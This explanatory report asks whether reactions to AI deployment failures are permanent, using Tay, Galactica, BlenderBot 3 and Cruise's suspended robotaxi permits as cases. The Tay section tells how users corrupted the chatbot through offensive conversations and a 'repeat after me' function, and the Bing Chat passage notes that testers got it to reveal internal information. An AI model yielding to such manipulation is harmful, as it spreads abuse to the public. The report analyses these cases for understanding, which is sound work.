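# Permanent institutional and public reactions to AI deployment failures

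## When does a reaction to an AI failure count as permanent?

A deployment failure is harmful, offensive or false behaviour by an AI system after its developer has released it. Reactions to such failures range from a software update to the end of a line of business. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, an experimental chatbot, within days of its launch and apologised for its offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) called its output alarmingly plausible nonsense. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), three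 weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco.

The chatbot, the demo and the robotaxi service never came back. People usually cite them as examples of how a single failure can permanently rule out an option. If this is true, it matters a good deal to AI developers, because they improve their systems partly by releasing them and correcting what goes wrong, which requires a second try.

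In this report, a reaction to a failure is permanent if it removes an option and nobody undoes it, whatever the system or its owner does later. For example, a reaction is permanent if a company repairs its product, proves the repair and still cannot return. If the company never asks to return, outsiders may be unable to tell for years whether the reaction is permanent.

### Who reacts, and what they close

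Four kinds of actor react to AI failures. The developer can withdraw its own system. A regulator can stop the system under existing powers, and a legislature can pass a new law against it. Members of the public can complain, sue, or stop using the system.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get rid of harmful algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded by the time of writing. It distinguishes action "from above", by organisations that own or oversee a system, from action "from below", by the people whom the system affects. According to the paper, the decision to abandon a system comes from above, usually after calls from below. Public anger therefore mostly takes effect through someone else's decision, although people sometimes act directly, as some Amazon drivers did when they put stickers over the lenses of AI cameras introduced to watch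 them. This matters for permanence because an organisation can reverse its own decision, whereas a developer has no one to ask to reverse a loss of public trust.

Reactions also vary in scope. The narrowest end a single product, such as Tay. Others remove one capability. Since 11 November 2026, the DMV has barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from California's freeways, but the cars still carry passengers on surface streets. A broader reaction shuts a company out of a market, as happened to Cruise in California. The broadest shuts out a whole technology. For example, until April 2026 California barred all driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from its roads, whoever built them, although that ban did not follow from any one crash.

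A reaction can be permanent for one company without being permanent for its industry. Cruise's robotaxis are gone from California, yet Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state so far, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Whether the 2023 closure was permanent therefore depends on whether the question is about Cruise or about robotaxis in general. Permanence can also vary by place. Dozens of American police departments used the crime-prediction program PredPol, and Johnson and colleagues note that some places abandoned it and others did not.

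### Withdrawal, suspension, revocation and ban

Newspapers use the word "ban" for nearly every restriction that follows an AI failure. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) opens by calling Waymo's taxis "banned" from the freeways, then reports that the order lasts only until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. A company can end that kind of ban by fixing its software, but not one set by statute. It is therefore useful to distinguish restrictions by who decides and what must happen before the company can return.

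| Reaction | Who decides | What it takes to return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal | The developer | The developer changes its mind |
| Suspension | A regulator | The permit holder meets the regulator's conditions |
| Revocation | A regulator | The former holder applies afresh and qualifies again |
| Ban | A regulator or a legislature | The body that made the rule changes it |

In theory, a withdrawal is the easiest of these reactions to reverse, since the developer needs nobody's permission. Waymo voluntarily took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and put them back in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts, before the DMV intervened that November. But a developer's announcement at the time is a poor guide to whether a withdrawal will last. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces a notice in which the Galactica team wrote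 that it had "paused the demo for now". Four years later, the demo is still down.

A suspension with no end date can last forever without anyone deciding that it should. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it gave the company the steps for applying to get them back but set no time limit, and it would approve nothing until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order on the testing permit, the department gave Cruise 60 days to demand a hearing, but said that a demand would not lift the suspension in the meantime (California DMV, 2023).

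Under rules it adopted in April 2026, the California DMV can also restrict a permit instead of suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars, shrink the area they cover, limit them to certain roads, weather or hours, or require a test driver in the vehicle again. A restriction is best understood as a suspension of part of a permit, and Waymo's freeway order is an example. The permit holder can submit data on how it has dealt with the fault, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

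In California, a revoked permit can be restored, although revocation ordinarily ends a permit. When the DMV acted against Cruise, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* required a company to stop deploying until the department had verified its corrections and had either lifted the suspension or withdrawn the revocation. *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*, in the same code, made the same provision for test vehicles. The 2026 rules require the department to lift even a revocation once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies. Revocation in California is therefore similar to a severe suspension. The DMV did not revoke Cruise's permits, so it is slightly misleading to say, as people often do, that Cruise "lost" them.

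Under a ban, even a company that builds a faultless truck has to wait for the rule to change, along with all its competitors. It matters a great deal which body made the rule. In 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to keep heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, as Mishra (2026) recalled for Reuters. The DMV's own prohibition stayed in place, but the DMV could remove it and later did (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Had Newsom signed the bill, the DMV's decision would probably not have been enough, and the trucking companies would have had to go back to the legislature.

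### "Has not returned" and "cannot return"

None of these definitions settles whether a given closure is permanent, because they describe how it would be reversed, not whether anyone could actually have reversed it. In most cases the only evidence is that a system is absent, which is weak evidence for at least two reasons.

A suspension may last because the company's owner stopped trying to have it lifted. Cruise had a list of steps toward reinstatement, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than fourteen months after the suspension. Cruise never completed the steps, so nobody can know whether the DMV would have returned its permits if it had.

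Recent reactions are hard to classify because too little time has passed. Waymo's freeway restriction was less than a month old at the start of December 2026. It was far too early to count it as permanent, but counting it as temporary would also have been a forecast. Statisticians call such observations censored because the study ends before the event of interest, in this case the end of the restriction, has had a fair chance to happen. Waiting longer does not always solve the problem. Ten years have passed since Microsoft withdrew Tay, and chatbots have changed so much that nobody would want to relaunch one from 2016. Tay's absence today is therefore little evidence of how people would have received a repaired version in 2017.

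The clearest evidence of permanence would be a refusal after a system's owner came back with a demonstrated fix, especially if this happened more than once. A rule that offers no route back would also count, at least while it stands. Without either, permanence is inferred from silence in the record, and the strength of that inference depends on the case.

To judge whether a reaction is permanent, it helps to ask what it stopped, who could allow it again, and whether anyone has tried to bring it back. In Waymo's case, the California DMV stopped driverless operation only on freeways in that state, and it can lift the restriction. Waymo says it is working with the state to resume, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction doesn't look permanent so far, although the DMV points out that the latest incidents came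 after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May.

Older cases are less clear, particularly about who could have reopened them. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) have overlapping powers over robotaxis in California. The DMV's suspension did not cover Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver, but the CPUC's undated table, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, lists all three of the company's CPUC permits as suspended, including one for a service with drivers. Reopening a passenger service would have required both agencies to agree.

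A company may make only a partial attempt to return after a failure. *Cruise Returns to Bay Area a Year After Pedestrian Crash*, in Government Technology, reported that in September 2024 Cruise sent human-driven mapping cars back to two towns near San Francisco and planned supervised tests with up to five autonomous cars. This was still far short of a driverless taxi service.

### The case against permanence

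A strong rival view is that most reactions to AI failures are temporary, and those that look permanent have some other cause, usually money or competition. On this view, people blame the failure because it was the most recent visible event.

The Californian rules fit this view well. They give companies a way to return after any sanction, including revocation, and the state has since opened its roads to a class of vehicle it had excluded entirely. GM's explanation for giving up on robotaxis also fits. GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money it would need to expand the business, and did not mention the accident or the permits. GM did not give up on self-driving cars, nor did California shut it out permanently. La Opinión's *GM acelera las pruebas de autos autónomos en EE.UU* (2026) reported that by March 2026 GM was testing automated driving on public roads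 in California and Michigan, with professional drivers at the wheel, and aiming to sell cars that need no supervision by 2028.

Engadget's *GM ends support for Cruise robotaxis* gives a different explanation for the same decision. It calls the damage to public trust after the accident an "insurmountable hurdle" for GM, but offers no direct evidence for this. Still, a company's press release is not a neutral source on its motives either, and investors would presumably rather hear about capital discipline than about lost trust. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, had the reverse problem. They suspect that shareholder pressure or financial projections lay behind some decisions for which the public record gives other reasons.

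It is harder still to separate the failure from the financial reasons for leaving, because the failure can cause them. During a suspension, the company keeps paying its engineers while carrying no passengers, and competitors get ahead. If the owner then leaves because the market is too crowded, that reason may be true and still owe much to the accident. It is hard to know from outside GM how much of its decision came about this way.

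The two views lead to different predictions about owners that still have the money and motive to return. If permanence is real, some of these owners will repair their systems, ask to return, and fail. If the rival view is right, nearly all of them will succeed after a delay, and the systems that stay away will be those whose owners lost interest or ran short of money. Cases in which the owner never tried to return are consistent with both views.

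## What did Microsoft and Meta give up when they withdrew Tay and Galactica?

Microsoft and Meta could have brought their systems back. They had plenty of money, needed no regulator's permission, and described the interruption as temporary. Tay and Galactica are therefore useful for testing whether a public failure alone can keep a system from returning.

Both companies gave up less than people often suppose. Microsoft abandoned Tay but went on making other chatbots. Meta closed the website where anyone could try Galactica, but the model is still free to download. It is harder to say whether Meta also gave up a chance to lead the market that OpenAI's ChatGPT opened thirteen days later.

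### How Twitter users corrupted Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a teenage girl. It was a research project on casual conversation, and Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that such chatbots might never become products.

Microsoft first trained Tay on anonymised public data. Tay then saved its conversations with users, which became further training material and helped it adapt its style to each person. It was meant to improve the more people talked to it. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, explained that the team had stress-tested Tay and then chosen Twitter because so many people could talk to it there.

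This gave strangers two ways to make Tay post offensive text. They could hold offensive conversations with it, which then influenced what it wrote, or they could tell it to repeat their words using a "repeat after me" function, which the technology news site Neowin described at the time. Repetition requires no learning, and Microsoft could have stopped it by removing the function. But people shared the resulting tweets without the instructions that had prompted them, so readers could not easily tell whether Tay had learned to write such text or had copied it.

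Pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, got Tay to deny the Holocaust, praise Hitler and abuse women. Microsoft tried deleting the tweets, but Tay kept posting more. The company shut Tay down about 16 hours after launch, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Lee published the apology on Friday, 25 March, two days after the launch. He admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Vanian noted that he did not explain what the oversight was. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* puts more of the blame on Microsoft. It treats Tay's failure as a series of design flaws, and cites Caroline Sinders's argument that a bot which people can teach to be racist is badly designed. If Tay failed because of its design, Microsoft could have fixed it.

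Lee promised that Microsoft would bring Tay back once it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". The condition was demanding because no company can show that it has anticipated every attack. Lee gave no date, and only Microsoft could judge whether it had met the condition.

Tay came back briefly, by accident, on 30 March. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that it began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and explained that it had activated Tay inadvertently during testing. A company representative said that Tay would stay offline "while we make adjustments" (*Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on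 Twitter*, The Star, 2016). The accident is good evidence that Microsoft was still working on Tay a week after the launch, and that Lee's promise was more than a polite way of closing the project.

### Microsoft's other chatbots

Microsoft gave up the name Tay and a design that let strangers influence the chatbot so freely, but it could still offer the public a chatbot for casual conversation. It replaced Tay with Zo, which was more restricted and avoided subjects such as politics and religion. Not everyone liked Zo either, and Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* (2018) commented on both chatbots. A chatbot can return under a damaged name, as South Korea's Iruda later did, but Microsoft had little reason to keep the name Tay.

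Throughout the Tay episode, Microsoft also had a successful chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which it had released in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites reports that millions of young people were confiding in it about heartbreak and lost jobs. By the time Tay launched, XiaoIce was chatting with 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Its success led Microsoft to try a similar project in the United States.

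Vanian suggests that censorship explains much of the difference between Tay and XiaoIce. XiaoIce learned from a heavily policed internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped a campaign like the one against Tay. But according to Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*, XiaoIce reportedly went offline on the messaging service WeChat in 2017 after criticising the Chinese government, and when it came back it would not discuss anything politically sensitive.

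Microsoft responded much more mildly in February 2023, when its next prominent chatbot, Bing Chat, misbehaved. Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's technology and was then open to a limited group of testers. Journalists and researchers got it to become "emotional", reveal internal information or lose track of the conversation. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (each one question and one reply) per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

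Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, as it told testers in *The new Bing & Edge*. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Most people would therefore hardly notice the cap, although some soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 60 turns, then to 100 on 24 February. On 8 March, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), the daily limit rose to 120 and the session limit to 10, double what it had been less than three weeks earlier.

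Microsoft defended public testing of Bing Chat with much the same argument that Lee had made for Tay. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long and intricate conversations, and that it had opened Bing Chat to testers precisely to find unusual cases. Microsoft held the same view in 2016 but still withdrew Tay.

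The most obvious reason for the change is that Bing Chat mattered far more to Microsoft's business than Tay, which was an experiment. Microsoft was reportedly investing another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) described a fierce race among the large technology companies to release chatbots. Bing Chat's fault was also easier to contain. Its worst behaviour came in long sessions, which Microsoft could shorten, whereas a Twitter user could make Tay repeat a slur in a single message. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

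### Galactica's two days online

Galactica was a family of language models built by Papers with Code, a team inside Meta. The largest had 120 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The team trained the models on 106 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and about 83% of these came from 48 million scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Most large language models of the time learned from vast, unselected scrapes of the web, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better for science.

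Galactica outperformed other language models on some tests. It scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters. Taylor and colleagues also made much larger claims, predicting that language models would become the next interface between people and scientific knowledge and suggesting that a model could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They used Galactica to help write the paper that introduced it.

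Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. Scientists soon found that it wrote confident summaries of research that did not exist, sometimes crediting invented papers to real authors. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quoted Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes". The demo also drew criticism for returning nothing on some topics. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters.

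Galactica produced false references because it predicted citations as it did any other text. Taylor and colleagues had marked the citations in its training data with special tokens so that it could suggest a reference to fit a passage. Even if it had not learned of a suitable paper in training, it could still produce a title and authors that looked right.

One setting made this worse. Ross Taylor, who led the research, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that for the demo the team had raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. Meta could have lowered the temperature in minutes, but that would not have solved the problem. According to the model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*,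 Galactica often hallucinates, or states false things as if they were true, especially about less popular scientific concepts.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, 17 November, two days after opening it. Most reports say it lasted three days, which is correct only if both the first and last days count. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter published the following week, also gives two days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced the closure: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

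Meta never withdrew the Galactica model itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still offered the largest version under a non-commercial licence and counted 701 downloads in the previous month. That version's 120 billion parameters fill about 240 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision. The withdrawal therefore mainly affected people who wanted to try Galactica in a web browser, while researchers with enough computing power could keep using it.

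### Why did Meta close the demo?

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company withdrew Galactica because it wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, but the public treated it as a finished product. She also said Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and would manage such a release more carefully in future.

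This is partly true, but Meta had helped create those expectations. It advertised that Galactica could summarise academic literature and generate wiki articles, and the paper presented it as a potential replacement for search engines. People who asked it for a wiki article and complained about the errors were testing a claim Meta had made.

Taylor put more of the blame on the team. In a statement that Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, far fewer than worked on comparable models elsewhere. They were overstretched, "lost situational awareness" and released a base model without checks. A base model is trained to continue text, but not to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. The team had put four warnings about hallucination on the demo and assumed that people would accept the model's faults to see what it could do.

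In an interview with Lambert, Taylor said there were further reasons for taking down the demo that would astonish people, but was not sure about being free to discuss them. The public record of the decision is therefore incomplete, and the outcry may not fully explain the closure.

### Why BlenderBot 3 stayed online

Three months earlier, on 5 August 2022, Meta had released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. This failure was in some ways closer to Tay's than Galactica's was, but Meta left the demo running rather than withdrawing it.

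Pineau defended the decision on 8 August, in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Pineau wrote that the offensive replies were painful to see, but that public demos were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged only 0.11% of the chatbot's rated messages as inappropriate.

Meta had also taken precautions with BlenderBot 3. Users had to confirm that they understood the chatbot could make false or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it deliberately. They could mark a bad reply and give a reason. Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 did not learn continuously from what people typed. According to the technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), any further training would happen in large batches, which gave researchers time to screen the conversations first.

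The demo eventually led to a better model. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues drew on more than 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share. About 30% of the participants had been hostile, sending toxic messages or trying to trick the chatbot. The researchers used paid raters and users' feedback to sort the chatbot's replies into good and bad, then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%.

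The data also showed that Pineau's early figure understated the problem. BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies 0.6% of the time in ordinary conversations and 2.4% of the time in hostile ones, well above the 0.11% that users had flagged in the first few days. Meta would probably not have learned this if it had closed the demo that week.

BlenderBot 3 is the best available comparison for Galactica because Meta faced similar criticism for both in the same year. Bad press alone did not force Meta to close the BlenderBot 3 demo, and the case shows that a flawed system could yield useful data if it stayed online. The comparison is imperfect because people expect less accuracy from a chatbot made for entertainment than from a tool that writes scientific articles, and because false science can mislead readers who never used the tool.

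BlenderBot 3 stayed online, but it did not become popular either. LeCun called the chatbot boring "because it was made safe" in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. For example, the chatbot would change the subject if a user asked about religion.

### ChatGPT and the first Llama

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also made things up, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. More than a million people used it in its first five days, and VentureBeat reported an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

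ChatGPT's success showed that the public did want a fallible language model, despite the reaction to Galactica. But the public might not have welcomed Galactica even if Meta had kept it online, because ChatGPT was easier to use and OpenAI had not presented it as an authority on science. Taylor thinks the chat format was a large part of ChatGPT's success.

Taylor also doubts that a better model would have saved Galactica. Many people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election, and Taylor argues that a company with "less reputational baggage" was always going to start the boom in language models. Yet Taylor told Lambert in the same interview that Galactica would have succeeded in some reruns of history. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the first suggests that Meta's reputation doomed the launch, while the second suggests that luck decided the outcome and a second attempt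 might have worked.

The episode did affect how Meta released its next model. When Llama came out on 24 February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Asked why, LeCun replied that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face" and told Meta that it would destroy the fabric of society. His reply was a sarcastic social media post, which is weak evidence about a corporate decision, but it fits Pineau's statement that Meta had applied the lessons of Galactica to its later models.

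This caution did not last. Someone leaked Llama's weights, the files that contain its parameters, about a week after the release. Meta's most visible retreat from open release, the form that researchers had to fill in for the first Llama, lasted about five months, until the company released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. By the time of the interview with Lambert, Taylor thought Meta had a very good reputation for its open models, so whatever distrust the company faced in 2022 was not permanent.

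### Were the withdrawals permanent?

The three questions from the previous section have fairly clear answers for both systems.

| Question | Tay | Galactica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the withdrawal stop? | A Twitter chatbot that learned from its users | A free public demo |
| Who could allow it again? | Microsoft | Meta |
| Has anyone tried to bring it back? | Microsoft was testing it a week after launch, but later replaced it with Zo | Meta has not reopened the demo, though it left the model available |

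Both withdrawals have lasted, so in a narrow sense they look permanent. The evidence would be stronger if either company had tried to bring back a repaired system and had it rejected, but neither did. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* presumed that Meta planned to release an improved Galactica. Instead, Meta moved on to Llama, just as Microsoft moved on to Zo. Software is routinely replaced, and both systems would probably have been replaced within a few years even if nothing had gone wrong.

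The withdrawals left the companies' broader options open. Microsoft later offered chatbots to far more people than ever used Tay. Meta improved a chatbot through conversations with the public, including hostile ones, which was a version of what Microsoft had attempted with Tay. The engineering problem behind Tay's failure was therefore at least partly solvable, although the partial solution took seven years and came from a different company.

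### Did Meta lose its lead?

Some people would say that this account understates the damage to Meta. The company had a public chatbot nearly four months before ChatGPT and a strong scientific model two weeks before it, and then seemed to lose its nerve. Carpenter (January 2023) wrote in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* that it was "no coincidence" that Meta had been so quiet about adding generative AI to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp after the poor reception of BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. This would be an example of the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad first experience and so miss the evidence that would change their minds.

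The timing weakens the strongest version of this argument. If Meta had kept the demo open, Galactica would have had thirteen more days of public attention before ChatGPT arrived. A base model built by eight people probably could not have gained a lasting lead in that time. Any serious loss must have come from Meta's caution over the following months.

Meta also probably had no lead to lose. Taylor recalled that language models were not a priority for the company before ChatGPT, and guessed that OpenAI had about 200 people working mainly on them. Google was slow to release a chatbot too, which Carpenter and others attributed to the greater risk to its reputation. Since Google hesitated without a failure like Galactica, Meta might have hesitated even if Galactica had not failed.

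Lambert thinks Galactica's failure may even have helped Meta by showing its leaders how much language models mattered. Llama appeared just over three months after the demo closed and was a great success with researchers. Taylor attributes this partly to Meta going second, since it could wait for OpenAI to show what people wanted and then offer something similar openly. Llama 4's failure is a more immediate cause of Meta's recent difficulties. Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* that LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg sidelined the company's generative AI group after the model flopped.

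The evidence that Meta lost its lead by withdrawing Galactica is weak. It could plausibly have lost several months, but nobody can measure the delay without knowing what Meta would have released otherwise. The smaller losses are easier to identify. Taylor's team had agreed with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to provide a writing assistant that could suggest citations, and that plan seems to have gone no further.

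The Galactica team also lost most of the information it had hoped to gain. It had launched the model early partly to find out what scientists would ask, so that it could train later versions to answer those questions well. But Galactica was online for only two days, and many of its users were trying to make it fail, while BlenderBot 3 stayed online long enough to collect hundreds of thousands of conversations.

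## What ended Cruise's robotaxi service in California?

People usually blame the end of Cruise's robotaxi service in California on a crash in which one of its cars seriously injured a woman, on Cruise's failure to tell regulators everything about the crash, or on the cost of competing with Waymo. Cruise needed permission from two California agencies to restart the service, whereas Microsoft and Meta could have reopened Tay and Galactica at any time.

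Cruise was expanding when the crash happened. It had run driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022. Less than two months before the crash, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let it extend that service. The director of the DMV was scheduled to visit Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss a larger fleet.

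### The crash on 2 October 2023

The most detailed public account of the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Its analysis is an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a red light on Market Street. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

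| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

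Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably would have hit her too. People take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed more than a second to brake, but only 2.9 seconds were available.

A computer can react faster than that. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman entirely if it had begun braking by the moment she landed, about two seconds after the Nissan struck her. The car had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not account for what would happen to her if they collided. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several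 possible ways to avoid the first impact. Exponent's timings seem to support this argument more than its conclusion does.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could either bring the car to an emergency stop and keep it there, or pull it over to the edge of the road to avoid blocking traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car was hit.

The software tracked nearby objects with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and inferred the point of impact from their positions just before the collision. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar detected only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. It treated this as less severe than a frontal collision and had the car pull over.

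A second error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. It stopped after about 20 feet because the woman's body was interfering with a rear wheel, and the software registered the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car.

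The car drove on because its software was mistaken about her position, not because it failed to recognise her as a person. The software did lose track of her after the Nissan hit her, and classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. But Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because the software responded to a collision with a pedestrian as it did to one with any other object that was not a vehicle.

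A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never tracked them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. By that standard, the first impact was excusable but the dragging was not.

Cruise fixed the specific fault quickly. In early November 2023 it recalled the software on 950 cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded the company's statement that an updated car would have stayed still. Koopman suggested an even simpler precaution, requiring a remote operator's approval before a car that has hit a pedestrian can move.

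It is less clear whether Cruise had wider safety problems. Koopman's longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), notes that both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent treated the company's safety practices as outside their scope. The DMV could not have judged from a repair to one piece of software whether Cruise could find the next fault before it hurt someone.

### What Cruise told regulators

Journalists initially blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise knew within minutes that this was wrong, because it had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman, though the video ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Cruise's executives spent much of the night trying to correct the story, and one complained to a colleague that the company was "under siege".

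At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven forward. By 6:28 a.m. employees had a 45-second, nine-camera video of the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed any officials that day.

Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging unless someone asked. Wood was presenting remotely over a poor internet connection, and the video froze or went blank during briefings for the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and probably the DMV. None of these officials asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

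That afternoon, Wood played the same video without trouble to San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The plan worked when the video played properly, but Cruise had no reason to risk a playback failure when someone could have described what happened.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the department saw. The DMV maintained that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had shown the full video, and a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Some employees seem to have realised that the officials had missed the dragging. Two people told Quinn Emanuel, second-hand, that a colleague at the meeting was relieved about this.

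On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from only six of them, without the low front views that best showed the impact and the dragging. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. On 16 October officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol accused the company of misleading them, and a highway patrol official said they felt "punked".

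NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but its *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of written reports on 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November. The CPUC heard about the crash by telephone. A Cruise employee remembered offering to show the video to the commission's analyst, who denied this under oath. Cruise sent the commission the video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned the car pulling over but omitted the dragging.

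Cruise gave journalists the least information. It kept showing them a video that ended before its car hit the woman, even after it had the full video. It also kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although its senior communications staff knew by the morning of 3 October that this was false.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead them?

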